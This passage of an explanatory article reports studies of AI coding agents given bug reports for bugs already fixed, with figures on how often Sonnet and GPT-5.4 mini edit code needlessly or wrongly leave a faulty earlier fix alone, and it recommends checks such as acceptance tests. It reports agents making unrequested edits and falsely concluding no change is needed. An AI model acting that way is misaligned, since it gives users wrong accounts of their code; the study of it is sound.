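According to a language model that classified the transcripts, Sonnet identified that the bug was gone in about 80% of the runs under each of the last two instructions. It often edited the code anyway, but was much more likely to leave it alone when it had permission to. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest also helped little, improving its rate only from 61.5% to 65.8%.

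People disagree about what should change. The ETH Zurich researchers think the deeper problem is training, which rewards models for producing a fix but not for concluding that none is needed. Doug Seven, who builds AI coding tools, argues in *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* that the instructions are the problem. The jump from 24% to 77% happened with the same model and code, and a request to "fix this bug" implies that there is a bug.

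Seven is right that the agents had an ability they weren't using. With permission to stop, they still fixed ordinary bugs about as often as before. But the permission caused a serious problem when an earlier agent had left behind a faulty fix. In 150 such tasks, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone 77.3% of the time with only the bug report, and 93.6% of the time when it also had permission to stop. For Sonnet, the rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. The permission made both models more willing to stop whether or not the code was right, so it doesn't seem to have improved their judgment about half-finished fixes.

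*Confident and Wrong* (2026) gives another reason not to expect too much from instructions. Adding a prompt meant to keep agents from misinterpreting the task barely changed their success rates. GPT-5's rose from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's fell from 65.2% to 64.8%.

ETH Zurich recommends the instruction as a stopgap, which is compatible with Seven's expectation that better training will help. A team can add the instruction today, but it should still check any claim that no change is needed. An acceptance test also helps. When the project already contained a test for the reported bug, the share of tasks in which agents correctly left the code alone rose from 65.0% to 72.7% for Sonnet and from 60.5% to 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, without the extra instruction.

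### Rules that nobody wrote down

None of these checks can uncover a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose the repair shop's owner never mentioned that jobs with no due date come first. The person writing the tests would not know to test for that rule, a reviewer would have no reason to object to the usual order, and ContextCov would have no instruction to convert. The work report could be accurate in every detail and still not mention the missing rule.

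As with the missing approval limit for fee reversals, the agent can at least list the choices it made, such as "jobs with no due date go last", so the owner can correct them. If the new code replaces an old system, running real data through both may also expose an unwritten rule, as it did for coderbyheart's invoices. If there is no old system, the shop could show the sorted list to whoever phones the customers and ask whether J-12 is in the right place.
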